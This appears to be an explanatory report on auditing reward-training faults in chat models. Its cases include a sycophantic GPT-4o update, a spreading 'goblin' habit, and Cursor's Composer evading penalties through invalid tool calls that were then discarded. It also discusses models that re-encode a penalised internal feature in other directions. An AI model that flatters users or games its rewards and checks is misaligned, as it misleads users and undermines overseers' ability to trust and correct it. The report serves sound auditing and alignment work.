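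Two new reward signals can each appear harmless when tested alone but cause a problem when combined. Suppose the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.1, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.3. If one new signal gets 15% of the weight and the main reward keeps 85%, the candid answer leads by 0.085 − 0.045 = 0.04. If both new signals get 15% and the main reward keeps 70%, the flattering answer leads by 0.09 − 0.07 = 0.02.

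OpenAI has not published the weights it used, nor has it separated the effects of thumbs-down and thumbs-up ratings, so the case is evidence about training on users' reactions in general and only partly about penalties. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

The company had checked the model in several ways before releasing it.

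| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | No test for release measured flattery |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | People may enjoy being flattered |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | They worried about tone and style, and nobody named flattery |

The A/B test was not fully independent of the training reward, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If those ratings favour agreeable answers, training will produce more such answers, and they will score as an improvement in the test. Similarly, Meta's chatbot earned extra hearts by saying goodbye.

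OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' impressions. It released the model because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch could have made the service unstable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first.

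OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when A/B results look good. On its alignment blog, OpenAI also describes a search for unforeseen faults, in which AI judges look through past conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong. This search could catch many faults, but probably not flattery, which tends to improve the user's mood at first.

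### What an auditor needs

Both investigations depended on information that a company could easily have thrown away.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every released checkpoint, with its system prompt and settings | Rerunning old versions to find when a change began |
| Reward code, with the version and weight of each term | Rescoring old outputs and finding out which terms changed |
| Samples of outputs with their separate rewards, including penalised and discarded ones | Comparing outputs to the same task and checking whether penalties were deserved |
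| The source of each training example | Finding a model's own habits in the data for its successor |
| Release decisions, with any objections | Checking which warnings the company had and why it overruled them |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends logging every rollout in full, along with each component of its reward. A total score can rise because the model is exploiting one component, and the total alone isn't enough to identify which. With a full log, researchers can also answer new questions about old runs without repeating them. OpenAI's comparison did this by counting mentions of goblins in a training run that wasn't designed for that purpose.

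Sampling discarded outputs separately is worthwhile because they don't appear in the training data. When Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls, Cursor was discarding the examples that contained those calls, so a log of the remaining examples would not have shown the behaviour.

A fairly small sample of penalised outputs is enough to estimate what share of penalties were wrong. If experts judge 60 of 200 penalised outputs to be good, about 30% of the penalties were wrong, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points.

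Keeping every released checkpoint is practical. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a release every five hours would add about 3.5 petabytes a year. With these checkpoints, an auditor can find an abrupt change quickly. A month at this pace has 144 releases. Testing the middle one shows which half contains the change, and repeating this on that half finds the release in at most eight tests. A gradual change has no single starting point, so the auditor has to test versions at regular intervals and compare the results with the dates on which rewards or data changed.

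An outsider may not have access to the reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes IR³, a method that reconstructs an approximate reward function from a model's outputs and breaks it down into recognisable features. The result is a hypothesis about what the developer rewarded, and the actual reward code is much better evidence.

### From correlation to cause

A reward that gives higher scores to outputs with goblins may be responding to the word itself or to something that comes with it, such as a playful tone. An auditor can separate these by editing the outputs and scoring them again. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests reward models this way. It adds a feature to the lower-scoring of two answers, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and rescores both. If the first score rises and the second falls, the reward model is probably sensitive to that feature.

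The edit test is easy to run, but a negative result doesn't rule out the reward as the cause. Suppose the Nerdy reward responds only to playfulness, and playful answers mention goblins more often. Deleting "goblin" from an answer would then leave its score unchanged, but training would still make the word more common, because the update raises the probability of every token in a playful answer.

The more direct test is to train again without the suspected reward term. Two copies start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts and settings, but one trains with the full reward and the other without that term. Each version needs several runs, since random sampling alone makes runs differ. A consistent difference between the two sets of runs is then an effect of the term, including effects a correlation can't capture, such as another reward cancelling this one or a habit spreading to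 other prompts.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with programming tests that sometimes accept wrong code. An audit before training predicted well where the wrong rewards would fall, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the wrongly granted reward went to code that was genuinely faulty, and the leak raised the model's reward by 8.37 points. Paired training runs found no measured change in ability on new problems, which the audit and reward figures alone would not have revealed. The untrained models had already made the same mistakes, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow even when training lasted twice as long.

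OpenAI hasn't published such a rerun for either case. It both removed the goblin reward and filtered the training data, so if a later model produced fewer goblins, it would be unclear how much each step contributed. For the GPT-4o update, removing one change at a time could also mislead. In the calculation with two new signals, removing either one restores the candid answer's lead, so each looks like the sole cause. An auditor would need four versions: one with both signals, one with neither, and one with each signal alone.

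Reruns are harder when the rewards come from users, because stored reactions are only enough to rerun one round exactly. To study several rounds, a company like Cursor would have to train two versions in parallel on separate groups of users, or replace the users with a reward model and accept its errors.

### What each remedy leaves behind

| Remedy | Effect | What remains in the weights |
|---|---|---|
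| Rollback | Restores an earlier checkpoint | Nothing from the later updates, good or bad |
| Removing the reward | Stops that reward from strengthening the habit | The habit as it stands |
| Filtering data | Stops later training from copying the habit | The habit, in any model that already has it |
| Counter-penalty | Makes the habit less likely | Often a weaker form of the habit, or a substitute |
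| Prompt instruction | Suppresses the habit while the instruction is present | The whole habit |

Rollback is the only one of these remedies whose result a developer knows in advance, because the old version has already been in use. It suited the GPT-4o update, which was a few days old and had a clear predecessor. The goblins built up over several generations of models, and going back to a version without them would have meant giving up months of improvements. A rollback also leaves stored data in place, so if the company later trains on ratings or outputs collected from the faulty version, it can teach the restored model the same fault.

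Removing a reward stops reinforcing the habit but does not train the model against it. Reversing the habit requires something else, such as a KL penalty towards a model that never had it. Further training on other material might help or hurt. He et al. found that unrelated training partly restored a suppressed fault. OpenAI found that a small amount of further fine-tuning, even on data unrelated to the original examples, could reverse emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Developers therefore have to measure the habit after each later stage of training.

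Filtering works best for the next model, if its training starts from weights without the habit. Deciding what to remove is difficult. A filter for "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed the raccoons and pigeons, and a filter for every animal would have removed legitimate answers about frogs. Flattery would be even harder to filter because no list of words identifies it.

A counter-penalty changes the weights directly, but the probability it removes may go to a close substitute. If "gremlin" is the next most likely word, penalising "goblin" may mostly make the model say "gremlin" more often. Penalties on a model's internal states can fail in a similar way. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that when training penalised the internal direction that carried an unwanted feature, the model learned to represent the feature in other directions.

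An instruction in the prompt is the fastest remedy. GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex includes an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). OpenAI has also published a command that starts Codex without this line, for users who want the model to mention creatures. The instruction doesn't change the weights, so a fair test of a lasting repair is to remove it and measure the habit again.

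Switching off parts of the network while it runs can be less effective than giving the model an instruction. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) identified four internal features linked to a learned behaviour and set them to zero as the model wrote, but the behaviour still appeared in 88% of cases. Fine-tuning the model with the same features switched off reduced this to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. The paper concludes that the behaviour was spread over many pathways, so removing it required changing the weights.

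These remedies work at different speeds, so a developer can combine them, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's prompt before restoring the old weights. Retraining without the faulty reward takes longer, but it is the only way to keep the useful parts of an update.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. They cover uses such as hiring, education and medical devices. A general chatbot or coding assistant usually isn't covered unless a company turns it into, say, a tool for ranking job applicants. Article 15(4) requires a design that limits the risk of biased outputs feeding back into the system, as the compliance guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* explains. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider determined the change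 in advance and documented it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a regulation think tank, adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, which is hard to guarantee when training depends on future user reactions. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk classification and requirements, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 43 and 72 were not postponed, but they have little practical effect until systems count as high-risk. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design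 later changes significantly. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order some providers, including those whose products run on their own general-purpose models, to keep the data and documents needed to check compliance.
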